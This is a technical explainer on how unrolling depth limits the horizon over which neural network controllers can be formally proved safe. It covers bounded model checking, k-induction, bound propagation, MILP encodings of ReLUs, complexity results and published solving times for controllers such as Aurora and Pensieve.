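# How unrolling depth limits the horizon over which neural controllers can be proved safe

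## What is unrolling, and what does a bounded proof establish?

A neural controller is a neural network that steers another system. At regular intervals, it receives measurements of that system and returns an action. Engineers have trained such controllers for drones, cars, spacecraft and Internet traffic, usually by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards for good outcomes. Tests can expose a controller's failures but can't show that none remain, because there are usually infinitely many possible situations. Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that no permitted situation leads to a failure.

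A controller acts at every time step, and each action affects later measurements. To prove something about a whole run, a verifier therefore usually analyzes several copies of the network together, one per time step, connected by a model of how the system responds. This copying is called unrolling, and the number of copies in a single problem is the unrolling depth, k. The provable horizon is the largest number of steps for which a verifier completes a proof within stated time and memory limits.

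### The controller in its loop

*Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) studies a small spacecraft that has to dock with a larger one. The system's state consists of the craft's position relative to its target and its velocity, each in two dimensions. The controller takes these four numbers and returns two thrust forces. The equations of orbital motion then give the position and velocity one time step later, which become the controller's next input. One safety rule is a speed limit that tightens as the craft gets closer.

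The same loop appears in a general form in Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*. If xₜ is the state at step t, u(xₜ) the network's action and δ the length of a time step, the next state is

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + (F(xₜ) + B·u(xₜ) + ε)·δ

where F describes how the system moves by itself, the matrix B how the action affects it, and ε a bounded disturbance.

Much of the work on verifying controllers covers only a single pass through this loop. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give the example of a robot that can go forward, left or right. A single-decision check might establish that the robot never chooses "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead, even with some noise in its sensors. That check needs one evaluation of the network and no model of the surroundings. To prove that the robot never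 hits anything on its way, the verifier also has to follow the effect of each decision on the next. A controller can pass the single-decision check at every step and still fail over a long run, because small errors compound.

### The k-step query

Most networks in this field consist of weighted sums and ReLUs. A ReLU is the function max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. A verification query combines a network N with a condition P on its inputs and a condition Q on its outputs, where Q normally describes the behaviour to exclude. The verifier checks whether any input satisfies P and produces an output that satisfies Q. SAT (satisfiable) means that such an input exists, and the verifier returns one as evidence. UNSAT means that no such input exists, which proves the desired property. If the verifier runs out of time, safety is neither proved nor disproved. A complete solver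 would always reach the correct answer given unlimited time.

Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, extended such queries to sequences of decisions with a tool named whiRL. The technique, bounded model checking, comes from the verification of hardware and software. A user supplies three ingredients. I(x) is true if x is an allowed initial state, T(x, x′) is true if the system can move from x to x′ in one step under the network's action, and B(x) is true if x is a bad state. The k-step safety query is then

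∃ x₁, …, xₖ : I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ (B(x₁) ∨ … ∨ B(xₖ))

The query is whether a sequence of k states can start in an allowed initial state, follow k − 1 possible transitions, and include a bad state. It needs k copies of the network, one for each state, because whether any state is bad, including the last, can depend on the action the network takes in it.

The same paper illustrates the encoding with a toy network that has two inputs, a and b, two hidden layers of two ReLUs each, and one output. The first hidden layer computes ReLU(a + 2b + 1) and ReLU(−5a + b + 2). When a = b = 1, these equal 4 and 0, the second hidden layer gives 0 and 9, and the output is −18. Eliyahu and colleagues place this network in an invented environment where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. After a positive output, the environment raises each input by at most ½, and after a zero or negative output,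 it lowers each by at most ½. The property to prove is that the output always stays below 10, and the unrolling depth is k = 3.

whiRL sets three copies of the network side by side, which makes one larger network with six inputs, x₁ to x₆, and three outputs, y₁ to y₃. The first copy takes x₁ and x₂, the second x₃ and x₄, the third x₅ and x₆. No connections run between the copies. The condition P does the joining:

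- all six inputs lie between −1 and 1;
- if y₁ > 0, then x₁ ≤ x₃ ≤ x₁ + ½ and x₂ ≤ x₄ ≤ x₂ + ½;
- if y₁ ≤ 0, then x₁ − ½ ≤ x₃ ≤ x₁ and x₂ − ½ ≤ x₄ ≤ x₂;
- y₂ constrains x₅ and x₆ in the same way, relative to x₃ and x₄.

(The indices follow the paper's prose; its printed formula contains slips.) The condition Q is that at least one of y₁, y₂ and y₃ is 10 or more. One run that satisfies P looks like this:

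| Copy | Inputs | First hidden layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | −18 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2.5, 0 | −9 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.25 | 2, 0 | −6 |

None of the three outputs reaches 10, so this run is not a violation. But other runs are possible, because the first two inputs could have been any pair in the permitted range, and after each output the environment could have lowered the inputs by a different amount. An UNSAT answer has to cover all of these runs.

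### How a verifier reaches an answer

Verifiers begin with bound propagation, which computes the range of possible values at each layer of the network in turn. If inputs a and b lie between −1 and 1, then a + 2b + 1 lies between −2 and 4, and −5a + b + 2 lies between −4 and 8. Each range contains both negative and positive values, so the bounds don't determine whether the ReLU applied to it is active (passing its input through) or inactive (returning zero). Such a ReLU is called unstable. If both inputs were between 0.8 and 1, the ranges would be 3.4 to 4 and −2.2 to −1. The first ReLU would then always be active and the second always inactive, so each would reduce to a linear function.

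These ranges are an overapproximation. They contain every value that can occur, so a proof based on them is sound. They may also contain other values, because the arithmetic treats the two sums as independent even though both use the same a and b. In the toy example, the ranges alone limit the output to at most 9 for every permitted input, which is enough to answer the three-copy query with UNSAT.

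Usually the ranges are too wide for that, and the verifier has to split the problem into cases. It picks an unstable ReLU and treats "active" and "inactive" as two separate problems, each with tighter ranges than the original. If the ranges in one case exclude a violation, the verifier discards that case; otherwise it picks another ReLU and splits again. This procedure is called branch-and-bound. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, describe the search as a tree whose root is the original query and whose branches fix one ReLU after another. The search returns SAT as soon as one branch yields a real violation, and UNSAT only once the verifier has ruled out every branch. A conflict is a combination of ReLU phases that the verifier has shown to be impossible, and a verifier can store it to avoid exploring the same combination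 again.

Branch-and-bound can also split the range of inputs. Marabou, the verifier behind whiRL, supports both kinds of split (Wu, Isac and colleagues, *Marabou 2.0*, 2024). Its core is an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, which searches for values that satisfy a mixture of logical and arithmetical conditions. Marabou can also pass a query to a commercial solver for mixed-integer linear programs (MILP), which represent each ReLU's two phases by a variable that is either 0 or 1.

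### What SAT and UNSAT settle

A SAT answer to a k-step query comes with an initial state and a run from it to a bad state. That run shows that the encoded system is unsafe. Unlike an UNSAT answer, this conclusion is not limited to k steps, so no deeper check can overturn it.

A bounded proof applies to the system as encoded, which may differ from the real one. Often nobody can write down exactly how the environment will respond, so whiRL's users deliberately make T too permissive, admitting every real transition and perhaps some impossible ones. An UNSAT answer under such a T still holds for the real system, but a violation may be spurious because it may rely on a transition that never happens. In the toy example T is exact, so any violation would be genuine. Akinwande and colleagues also simplify time by replacing the continuous motion of their test systems with discrete steps. They warn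 that results for the continuous version do not automatically carry over, because the discrete system behaves differently.

An UNSAT result at depth k proves that none of the first k states of any run is bad, but state k + 1 could still be bad. Eliyahu and colleagues draw a small transition graph in which a bad state lies three transitions from the start, so the query is UNSAT for k = 1, 2 and 3, and SAT for k = 4. *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (2019) reports a bounded check of a trained pendulum controller that ran for about 30 minutes and found a counterexample at the 51st step. A check that stopped after 50 steps would have correctly proved those steps safe, even though the controller was unsafe. For this reason, Eliyahu and colleagues recommend starting with a small k and raising it as time and resources permit, though each increase makes the query harder to solve.

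### Depth, seconds and induction

The time covered by a proof of depth 50 depends on the length of each step. Akinwande and colleagues define the total horizon as T·δ, where T is here the number of steps and δ the duration of each. Fifty steps of 0.1 seconds cover five seconds of behaviour, while fifty steps of 0.02 seconds cover one. A finer time step follows the physical system more closely but requires more copies of the network to cover the same number of seconds. The twelve benchmark problems in *Closing the Loop* have between 10 and 50 steps, but ranking them by real duration also requires the δ for each.

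A proof can cover 50 steps without putting 50 copies in one query. Some tools compute the reachable set (all the states the system can be in at a given step), or a simpler set that encloses it, and start the next step from there. These tools can handle one copy at a time, but they lose some precision.

The letter k has another use that is easy to mistake for a horizon. In k-induction it is the length of a window that may begin anywhere in a run, and the result can hold for all time. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added this method to whiRL. For a safety property it takes two queries. The base case is the k-step query above, which has to come back UNSAT. The induction step drops the initial state:

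∃ x₁, …, xₖ₊₁ : T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ, xₖ₊₁) ∧ ¬B(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬B(xₖ) ∧ B(xₖ₊₁)

The induction step checks whether k safe states in a row, starting from any state at all, can lead to a bad one. Suppose both queries are UNSAT but some run reaches a bad state. The first bad state in that run cannot be among the first k states, because the base case excludes that. It cannot come later either, because k safe states would precede it, and the induction step excludes that. So no run of any length reaches a bad state. The toy network is the simplest case, because its output stays below 10 at every permitted state. The property therefore holds forever, and the three copies were unnecessary.

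Because the induction step can start from any state, a SAT answer may be a false alarm, in which the violating window begins in a state that the system never reaches from its real initial states. The verifier then has to try a larger k, and no k small enough to check is guaranteed to work. The new whiRL therefore alternates between the two kinds of query. It stops when the bounded query finds a violation, when the induction query returns UNSAT, or when time runs out.

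Amir and colleagues proved properties of unbounded runs by checking very short windows of consecutive states. They tested Aurora, a neural controller that sets the rate at which a computer sends data over the Internet. With k = 2 they proved that Aurora always eventually raises its rate if network conditions remain excellent, and with k = 5 that it eventually lowers its rate if conditions remain poor. The verifier searches for k consecutive states without the desired action. If no such window exists anywhere, no infinite run can avoid the action, so the results are not limited to horizons of two and five steps.

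The docking spacecraft was harder to verify. Mandal and colleagues tried to prove that after some number of steps, k, either the craft's distance from its target or its speed has decreased. The original network, with 256 neurons in each hidden layer, produced counterexamples in many regions at every k they tried. They then trained a smaller network, with 20 neurons per layer and a reward for heading straight at the target, and divided the starting states into 71 regions. The property held in all of them, with windows from 1 to 12 steps and a median of 3. To prove that the craft docks, they would also have to show that a craft moving towards its target keeps getting closer, which they left to future work.

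*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) reports that induction runs into trouble near the target in the same docking problem. Counterexamples cluster in a cone-shaped region where the craft has to make elaborate manoeuvres, and a window long enough to contain such a manoeuvre may be more than the verifier can handle. The formulas in *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) show that the induction step unrolls the network k + 1 times, one more than the bounded query at the same k. Induction removes the limit on how long a proven property lasts, but the verifier still has to analyse every copy of the network in the window.

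## Why does each added step make the proof harder?

Each added step puts another copy of the network in the query, so the query grows in proportion to k. The effort needed to solve it can grow much faster, because that depends mostly on how many ReLUs the verifier's bounds leave undecided and how many combinations of their phases the verifier has to rule out. With n ReLUs per copy, k copies contain kn ReLUs, which have up to 2ᵏⁿ combinations of phases, or activation patterns. For a controller with ten ReLUs, that is up to about a thousand patterns at k = 1, a million at k = 2 and a billion at k = 3.

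### The size of the query

Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks*, worked out exactly how much each step adds to the description of the reachable set for a linear system under neural control. The description consists of continuous variables between −1 and 1, binary variables that equal −1 or 1, and linear equations that connect them. If the state has d components and the network has n ReLUs, each step adds 4n continuous variables, n binary variables and d + 3n equations. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2023), which computes the states that lead to a target set, also reports linear growth, with six continuous variables per ReLU per step instead of four.

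In some encodings, the number of equations grows faster than linearly with the number of steps. Ortiz and colleagues stack the states of all steps into one long vector so that a single set describes whole runs. This repeats the equations for early steps for every later state, so the number of equations for k steps grows with 1 + 2 + … + k, or roughly k²/2.

Even a description of linear size can represent an enormous number of cases. Each combination of the binary variables selects one convex piece of the reachable set, so b binary variables allow up to 2ᵇ pieces. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) includes a test problem with a car whose controller has a single hidden layer of 500 ReLUs and runs for 50 steps. One query with all 50 copies of the controller would contain 25,000 ReLUs. A computer can easily store a problem of that size, but no solver could try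 2²⁵⁰⁰⁰ combinations one by one.

Size alone can also make the proof harder. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) study controllers with internal memory. They note that when such a controller is unrolled into an ordinary network, the network's size "blows up" with the number of steps, and that even a more compact encoding often leads to queries that solvers can't finish.

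### Ranges that widen while the state shrinks

How many of the ReLUs are undecided depends on the bounds that the verifier computes. The following invented system, which comes from no published study, keeps the arithmetic short. It has one state variable and two ReLUs per step:

x′ = x − 0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x)

If x is positive, the second ReLU returns zero and x′ = x − 0.5x. If x is negative, the first returns zero and x′ = x + 0.5·(−x). Either way, x′ = x/2. The two ReLUs are redundant because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) always equals x. Such pairs can carry a value unchanged through a layer that consists only of ReLUs. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) and *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) each use them this way in a proof.

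Suppose the state x starts between 1 and 2, and the property to prove is that x never falls below −0.5. The property is obviously true, since halving a positive number never makes it negative. But a verifier that uses interval arithmetic, the simplest form of bound propagation, has trouble proving it.

In the first step, x lies in [1, 2], so ReLU(x) also lies in [1, 2] and ReLU(−x) is zero. Using only these ranges, x′ can be as low as 1 − 0.5·2 = 0 and as high as 2 − 0.5·1 = 1.5, but its true range is [0.5, 1]. The lower end of the computed range combines x = 1 with ReLU(x) = 2, which no single x can produce. In the second step, the same calculation turns [0, 1.5] into [−0.75, 1.5]. That range extends below −0.5, so the property can be proved with intervals for the first step but not for the second.

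In the table, x₁ is the starting state and copy i of the network takes xᵢ as its input.

| Copy | Computed range of its input | True range | Unstable ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [1, 2] | [1, 2] | 0 |
| 2 | [0, 1.5] | [0.5, 1] | 0 |
| 3 | [−0.75, 1.5] | [0.25, 0.5] | 2 |
| 4 | [−1.5, 1.875] | [0.125, 0.25] | 2 |
| 5 | [−2.4375, 2.625] | [0.0625, 0.125] | 2 |

The true range halves at every step, while the computed range becomes 1.5 times as wide. This factor is the sum of the coefficients 1 and 0.5 with their signs ignored. Interval arithmetic can't subtract one from the other because it doesn't record that both multiply the same x. From copy 3 onwards, the computed range includes both positive and negative values, so both ReLUs are unstable, although in every real run the first is active and the second inactive.

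The total number of unstable ReLUs in the query is therefore 0, 0, 2, 4 and 6 for one to five copies. In a larger network, the number per copy usually rises more gradually, because the ReLUs switch at different points of the state space and a wider range takes in more of these points. While the number per copy is rising, the total grows faster than linearly with k. Once all n ReLUs in a copy are unstable, each further step adds n to the total.

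A verifier can avoid the widening by expressing later states in terms of the starting state. In copy 1 both ReLUs are stable, so x₂ = x₁ − 0.5·x₁ = 0.5·x₁. If the verifier keeps this formula instead of replacing it with the range [0, 1.5], it finds that x₃ = 0.25·x₁, x₄ = 0.125·x₁, and so on. These bounds are exact, leave every ReLU stable, and prove the property at any depth without case splits. They are exact only because no ReLU in this system changes phase when x starts between 1 and 2. When a ReLU can actually take either phase, a linear formula in x₁ is also an approximation.

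*Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober and How, 2024) describes the same choice for general systems. Concrete reachability is fast, but it restarts from an enclosing set after each step, which adds excess every time (wrapping error). Symbolic reachability avoids this excess by bounding the state at step t directly from the initial set, but it has to analyse t copies of the loop together and takes much longer as t increases. Calculating these bounds separately for every step up to k means analysing 1 + 2 + … + k copies in total.

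### What an undecided ReLU costs

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give a MILP encoding of an unstable ReLU that later work on neural controllers has adopted. Let z be the ReLU's input, y its output, a the binary variable for its phase, and l and u the computed lower and upper bounds on z, with l < 0 < u. The constraints are

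y ≥ z,  y ≥ 0,  y ≤ z − l(1 − a),  y ≤ u·a,  a ∈ {0, 1}

If a = 1, the third constraint becomes y ≤ z. Together with y ≥ z, this forces y = z, and since y ≥ 0, z can't be negative. If a = 0, the fourth constraint becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0 and z can't be positive. The two values of a therefore correspond to the two phases, and a stable ReLU, which has only one possible phase, needs no binary variable.

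Before trying both values of a, solvers usually let it take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program they can solve quickly. This relaxation overapproximates the original problem, so the solver can discard any case in which the relaxation contains no violation. Otherwise, the solver has to fix some of the binary variables to 0 or 1 and try again.

The bounds l and u determine how much the relaxation adds. For a given z, the largest y that satisfies the relaxed constraints is

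y = u(z − l)/(u − l)

which is the straight line from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u). The true ReLU lies below this line, and the distance between them is greatest at z = 0, where the ReLU returns 0 and the line reaches −ul/(u − l). In copy 3 of the halving system, l = −0.75 and u = 1.5 for the first ReLU, so the largest gap is 1.125/2.25 = 0.5. The second ReLU has the bounds −1.5 and 0.75 and the same gap. In copy 4 the gap is 0.83, and in copy 5 it is 1.26. The true values of x have meanwhile shrunk to about a tenth, so the relaxation's error has become much larger than the quantity it describes.

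For a single ReLU on its own, no linear relaxation can be tighter without excluding values of z and y that can actually occur. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a tighter relaxation is possible when z is itself a combination of other variables, and that a solver can then add further constraints. In the halving system, the missing constraint is that the outputs of the two ReLUs always differ by exactly x. Adding it would make the relaxation exact, but a general-purpose encoding treats the two ReLUs separately.

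### Why loose bounds slow the search

The linear program does better than interval arithmetic at first, because it contains the equations that link one step to the next. Suppose a solver receives the halving system with the ranges from the table as l and u. Copies 1 and 2 are linear, so the solver can derive that x₃ is exactly x₁/4 and at least 0.25. But the encoding of copy 3 still uses the loose bounds, and at x₃ = 0.25 it allows the first ReLU to return up to 0.67 instead of 0.25. The relaxation therefore allows x₄ to be as low as 0.25 − 0.5·0.67, or about −0.08, when the true minimum is 0.125.

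The errors then build up. The relaxation allows x₅ to fall as low as −0.44 and x₆ as low as −0.74. A single linear program can prove that x stays above −0.5 for up to four copies, but with five the relaxation contains a spurious violation, and the solver has to split the problem into cases.

One well-chosen split is enough at this depth. If the solver fixes the first ReLU of copy 5 as active, x₅ can't be negative, so x₆ can't be either. If it fixes that ReLU as inactive, x₆ is at least half of x₅, or about −0.22. Both cases satisfy the property. With six copies, the same split in the last copy still works. With seven, its inactive case permits a final state of −0.57, and the solver has to split again. (This calculation keeps the original ranges throughout. Many verifiers tighten them after each split, which helps.)

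How early the verifier can close each case matters more than the number of splits. If m ReLUs are undecided and the verifier closes a case after fixing d of them, it avoids checking up to 2ᵐ⁻ᵈ combinations. With 20 undecided ReLUs, closing a case after three splits avoids up to 131,072 combinations, while closing one after 15 avoids at most 32. Loose bounds leave more ReLUs undecided, and the verifier has to fix more of them before the relaxation can rule out a violation.

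An experiment by Tjeng and colleagues isolates the effect of the bounds. Their verifier checked whether small changes to an image of a handwritten digit could alter a network's classification. It normally calculated l and u for the slightly altered images only. In one variant, it calculated them as if the image could be anything, and the restriction to small changes was added afterwards. The problem and its answer stayed the same, but the average number of search nodes rose from about 2 to about 650, and the average solving time from 0.08 to 56 seconds. Another variant replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u, as some earlier encodings had done, and the average rose to 1,279 nodes. Replacing the bounds this way for copy 3 of the halving system would increase the largest gap from 0.5 to 0.75.

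The copies in an unrolled query are in a similar position to the first variant. The query's constraints imply that later states lie in a small region, but the bounds given to later copies may be wider than that region.

Tjeng and colleagues also compared two networks with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs each, trained by different methods. One had 121 unstable ReLUs on average and took 3.5 seconds per image, while the other had 546 and took 136 seconds. A network with 48,064 ReLUs, 312 of them unstable, took 46 seconds, and one with 500 ReLUs, 298 of them unstable, took 312 seconds. The number of unstable ReLUs predicted solving time much better than the total did, though it wasn't the only factor. In the slow 500-ReLU network, the verifier could not rule out any of the ten possible labels in advance, while in the large one it ruled out about seven. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness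 Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018), which used the same verifier, confirms the correlation but reports that some problems with few binary variables still took a long time.

These are old tests of single image classifiers, so they support the mechanism but give little evidence of how quickly the time rises with k. That has to be measured on unrolled controllers. Hosseini and colleagues apply the same idea to controllers in a loop. Their tool propagates bounds through the time steps, then uses the resulting ranges to fix the phases of as many ReLUs as possible before calling the MILP solver.

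### The hardness result

It is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies one set of linear conditions and produces an output that satisfies another. This limits what better bounds or cleverer searches can achieve. Katz and colleagues first claimed NP-completeness in the paper that introduced the solver Reluplex. Sälzer and Lange found flaws in both halves of the argument and repaired them.

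One half of the proof shows that the problem is in NP, meaning that anyone given the right hint can confirm a SAT answer quickly. The original argument used the violating input as the hint, but did not show that such an input can always be written down with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange use the phases of the ReLUs instead. Once every phase is fixed, the network is linear, and solving a linear program finds a violating input in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size).

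The other half shows that the problem is at least as hard as any other in NP. The proof translates logical puzzles into networks. In such a puzzle, known as 3SAT, each variable is true or false, each clause names three variables or their negations, and the aim is to make at least one of the three true in every clause. Each variable becomes an input of the network, and a few ReLUs check the clauses. The inputs are real numbers, so the network also needs a way to exclude values other than 0 and 1. The original construction let other values through. The repaired one uses the expression

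ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

which equals zero only if x = 0 or x = 1. A verifier that could answer every query about such networks quickly could also solve every 3SAT puzzle quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can. The networks don't have to be elaborate. The problem remains NP-complete with one hidden layer and one output.

NP-completeness describes the worst case over all networks and conditions, so a particular trained controller may still be easy to verify, since it may look nothing like an encoded logic puzzle. The problem is already NP-complete for a single copy, so the result doesn't show that time steps cause the difficulty. Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, because a solver can then try every combination of phases without the number of combinations growing with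 the rest of the problem. Stable ReLUs are linear and don't count towards the limit. So if an unrolled query never has more than, say, ten unstable ReLUs however large k becomes, it requires at most 1,024 linear programs, each of which grows only modestly with k.

*On the Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability* (Bazille, Bournez and colleagues, 2016) shows that repeated steps can create the difficulty. It studies continuous piecewise linear functions, a class that includes ReLU networks, and applies the same function repeatedly to a state with just two components. Deciding whether some state in a starting region reaches a target region within T steps is NP-complete, if T itself counts toward the size of the problem.

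The proof encodes the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to a given target. The first component of the state stores the position in the list and the total so far. The second stores a string of digits, one for each number, that specify which numbers to include. Each step reads the next digit and adds the corresponding number if the digit includes it. The starting region contains every possible string. Each additional number in the list adds one step and doubles the number of possible selections, while the state still has only two components. However, the function changes from one list to another and has more pieces for longer lists, so the theorem doesn't show that any one fixed controller becomes exponentially harder to verify as k grows.

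*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves that, with no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can always decide whether a system controlled by a ReLU network reaches a given set of states. This holds even if the controlled system is trivial and the network has a fixed number of layers, three inputs and three outputs. The problem is decidable for any fixed number of steps. Therefore, no general formula can give a depth k at which a bounded check would count as a proof for all time. If one existed, a verifier could calculate k, run the bounded check and decide the unbounded problem.

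### When growth stays mild

Some systems bring their states closer together at every step, and one might expect them to be easy to verify at any depth. The halving system shows that this isn't sufficient, because its states converge while its computed ranges spread out. The contraction has to be strong enough to survive the approximation. Consider a second invented system with smaller coefficients:

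x′ = 0.3x − 0.2·ReLU(x) + 0.2·ReLU(−x)

Each step now divides the state by ten. The coefficients add up to 0.5 with their signs ignored, so interval arithmetic halves the width of the range at each step. Starting from [1, 2], it gives [−0.1, 0.4], then [−0.11, 0.14], then [−0.061, 0.064]. Both ReLUs are unstable in every copy after the first, but no range extends below −0.11. Interval arithmetic alone therefore proves that x stays above −0.5 at every depth, and the verifier never has to determine whether any ReLU is active. Having many unstable ReLUs doesn't make the proof harder if the bounds are narrow enough to prove the property.

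The difficulty also depends on where the states converge. Both of these systems approach zero, where their ReLUs switch. If a system instead settles at a point where every ReLU's input is clearly positive or clearly negative, and the computed ranges become narrow around that point, the later copies contain no unstable ReLUs, so extra steps add only linear equations.

A small initial set delays the growth. If the halving system starts in [1, 1.1] instead of [1, 2], intervals prove the property for five steps instead of one, and the first unstable ReLUs appear in copy 4. The range still becomes 1.5 times as wide at each step, so making the initial range ten times narrower gains only four steps. Published benchmarks often start from small sets. Akinwande and colleagues, for example, place their car in a box 0.05 wide in each position coordinate and 0.01 wide in steering angle and speed. A proof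 from such a box doesn't cover starts outside it, and proving the property for a larger region with small boxes takes many queries.

Growth can also be mild because few activation patterns are possible. If the halving system starts in [−1, 1], both ReLUs are unstable from the beginning, and k copies have 4ᵏ nominal patterns. But a positive state stays positive and a negative one stays negative, so only two patterns apply to more than a single point. With ten copies, that is two out of 1,048,576. At x = 0, both ReLUs have zero input at every step, and the MILP encoding accepts a zero input under either phase, so this point is compatible with all 4ᵏ patterns. A solver therefore can't rule out the other patterns as infeasible and has to use its bounds to show that none contains a violation.

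The tent map, a textbook example of chaos, shows the opposite behaviour with the same number of ReLUs:

x′ = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5)

The tent map doubles values below 0.5 on the interval [0, 1] and maps the rest to 2 − 2x, so the state stays between 0 and 1. The first ReLU never changes phase in a real run. The second depends on which half of the interval the state is in, and every sequence of halves occurs for some range of starting points. After ten steps, 1,024 patterns can occur in real runs, each for its own interval of starting points of width 1/1,024, while the halving system still has two. Every further step doubles the tent map's number of patterns.

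## How fast does solving time rise in experiments?

Trained controllers could fall anywhere between the halving system and the tent map, so only measurements can show how quickly their solving time rises with depth. Few researchers have verified the same property at successive depths and published the times. In those experiments, each extra step typically multiplied the time by 1.5 to 5. This factor depended on the property and the encoding at least as much as on the size of the network.

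### Aurora and Pensieve in 2021

Eliyahu and colleagues timed the first version of whiRL on Aurora, the Internet rate controller. Aurora's network has 48 neurons and 30 inputs, which are the ten most recent values of each of three statistics. The latency gradient measures whether delays are growing. The latency ratio compares the current delay with the lowest one so far, and the sending ratio compares the number of packets sent with the number that arrive. The original neurons used a smooth activation function that whiRL's solver, Marabou, could not handle, so the team replaced them with ReLUs and retrained the network.

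One of their queries concerns a connection that loses at least half of its packets while delays stay low. Aurora should eventually lower its rate. A violation would be a loop of states in which it never does, and whiRL searched for such loops within k states. It found none, but the search took longer and longer:

| Depth k | ReLUs in the query | Time |
|---|---|---|
| up to 3 | up to 144 | seconds |
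| 4 to 6 | 192 to 288 | minutes |
| 7 and 8 | 336 and 384 | hours |
| 9 and 10 | 432 and 480 | no answer after 24 hours |

The ReLU counts are calculated at 48 per copy. whiRL ran on a single thread of a 2.5 GHz Intel Xeon processor with 16 GB of memory. The published times are only orders of magnitude, but they put bounds on the growth. If "seconds" means one second to one minute and "hours" means one hour to the 24-hour limit, the time rose between 60-fold and 86,400-fold from k = 3 to k = 7, or about 2.8-fold to 17-fold per step. Over the same four steps, the number of ReLUs slightly more than doubled.

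Widening ranges can't explain this rise. Each copy in the halving system received a wider range than the one before, but all copies in the Aurora query start from the same input limits, because every state in the loop has to show the same heavy losses and low delays. Simple bound propagation therefore leaves the same ReLUs undecided in each copy. Their total grows only in proportion to k, but the number of ways to combine their phases grows exponentially.

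Solving time also depends heavily on the property being checked, as a second Aurora query shows. Here the violation would be a loop in which Aurora leaves its rate exactly unchanged on a connection with no losses and almost no delay. whiRL took only seconds to rule this out at every depth up to 10, although at k = 10 the query contains the same 480 ReLUs as the one that ran for 24 hours without an answer. The difference is probably due to the range of the inputs. On the perfect connection, the sending ratio is exactly 1 and the two latency statistics can vary by no more than 0.02, so most ReLUs probably have a known phase from the start. On the lossy connection, the sending ratio can take any value from 2 upwards. The perfect-connection query also constrains the output much more tightly, requiring exactly zero rather than any non-negative value.

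Eliyahu and colleagues also tested Pensieve, a network of 384 neurons that chooses the resolution at which a video player downloads the next few seconds of video. Pensieve should not keep requesting high resolution when the connection is slow and the player has almost run out of video. whiRL proved that it does not for every depth from 2 to 8, and solving time rose from a few seconds to about an hour. If "a few seconds" means five, the time roughly tripled with each added step, on average.

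At k = 8, the Aurora query took longer than the Pensieve query, even though Pensieve's contains 3,072 neurons, eight times as many. Pensieve's starting states are much more restricted, because its runs begin just after the first piece of video has arrived at a default resolution, with zeros in the rest of the recorded history, whereas Aurora can begin in any state. Pensieve's inputs also include both download times and throughputs. Marabou can't easily express how these depend on each other, so Eliyahu and colleagues fixed one of them in each query.

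All of these times date from 2021. A new version of Marabou appeared in 2024, and Eliyahu and colleagues point out that splitting a query across several processors would also speed it up. Either change could make the same queries faster today without slowing the growth in solving time from one depth to the next.

### A window that took longer than a loop

whiRL 2.0 replaced the search for loops with k-induction, which looks for any k consecutive states in which Aurora fails to lower its rate, whether or not they form a loop. Amir and colleagues used a desktop computer with six 3 GHz cores and 32 GB of memory, and a version of Aurora with a single hidden layer of 48 ReLUs. The property for excellent connections took a few seconds at k = 2, and the property for heavy losses took about 4.5 hours at k = 5. These two times don't form a curve, because they belong to different properties.

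The first whiRL checked the same heavy-loss property for loops, and that search took only minutes at k = 5. The new query took hours, even though it ran on a machine with a faster processor and more memory. It allows many more candidate violations because it has more free inputs. A loop of five states repeats the same five observations of three statistics each, so 15 numbers determine all the inputs. A window of five states doesn't have to repeat, so more than 15 numbers are free.

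That count depends on what Amir and colleagues call a sliding window. Each Aurora state holds the last ten observations. At each step a new observation replaces the oldest, so consecutive states share nine. whiRL 2.0 adds this overlap to the query as a set of equations. If the first state holds observations 1 to 10, the second has to hold observations 2 to 11. Five copies of the network have 150 inputs, but with these equations only 14 observations, or 42 numbers, are independent. Without the equations, the solver could give the copies contradictory histories, and any violation it found that way would be spurious.

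Amir and colleagues also use bound tightening, which narrows the computed ranges so that fewer ReLUs remain undecided. In the halving system, for example, a solver could use the equations of the first two copies to narrow the third copy's input range from [−0.75, 1.5] to [0.25, 0.5] before encoding that copy. Both of its ReLUs would then be stable. In a larger network, tightening means solving extra optimization problems for many neurons, so it reduces the total time only if it saves more time in the later search than it takes. Amir and colleagues don't report how much either technique affected their solving times.

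The longer search produced a stronger result, because the induction proof covers runs of any length, while the first version of whiRL had ruled out only short loops.

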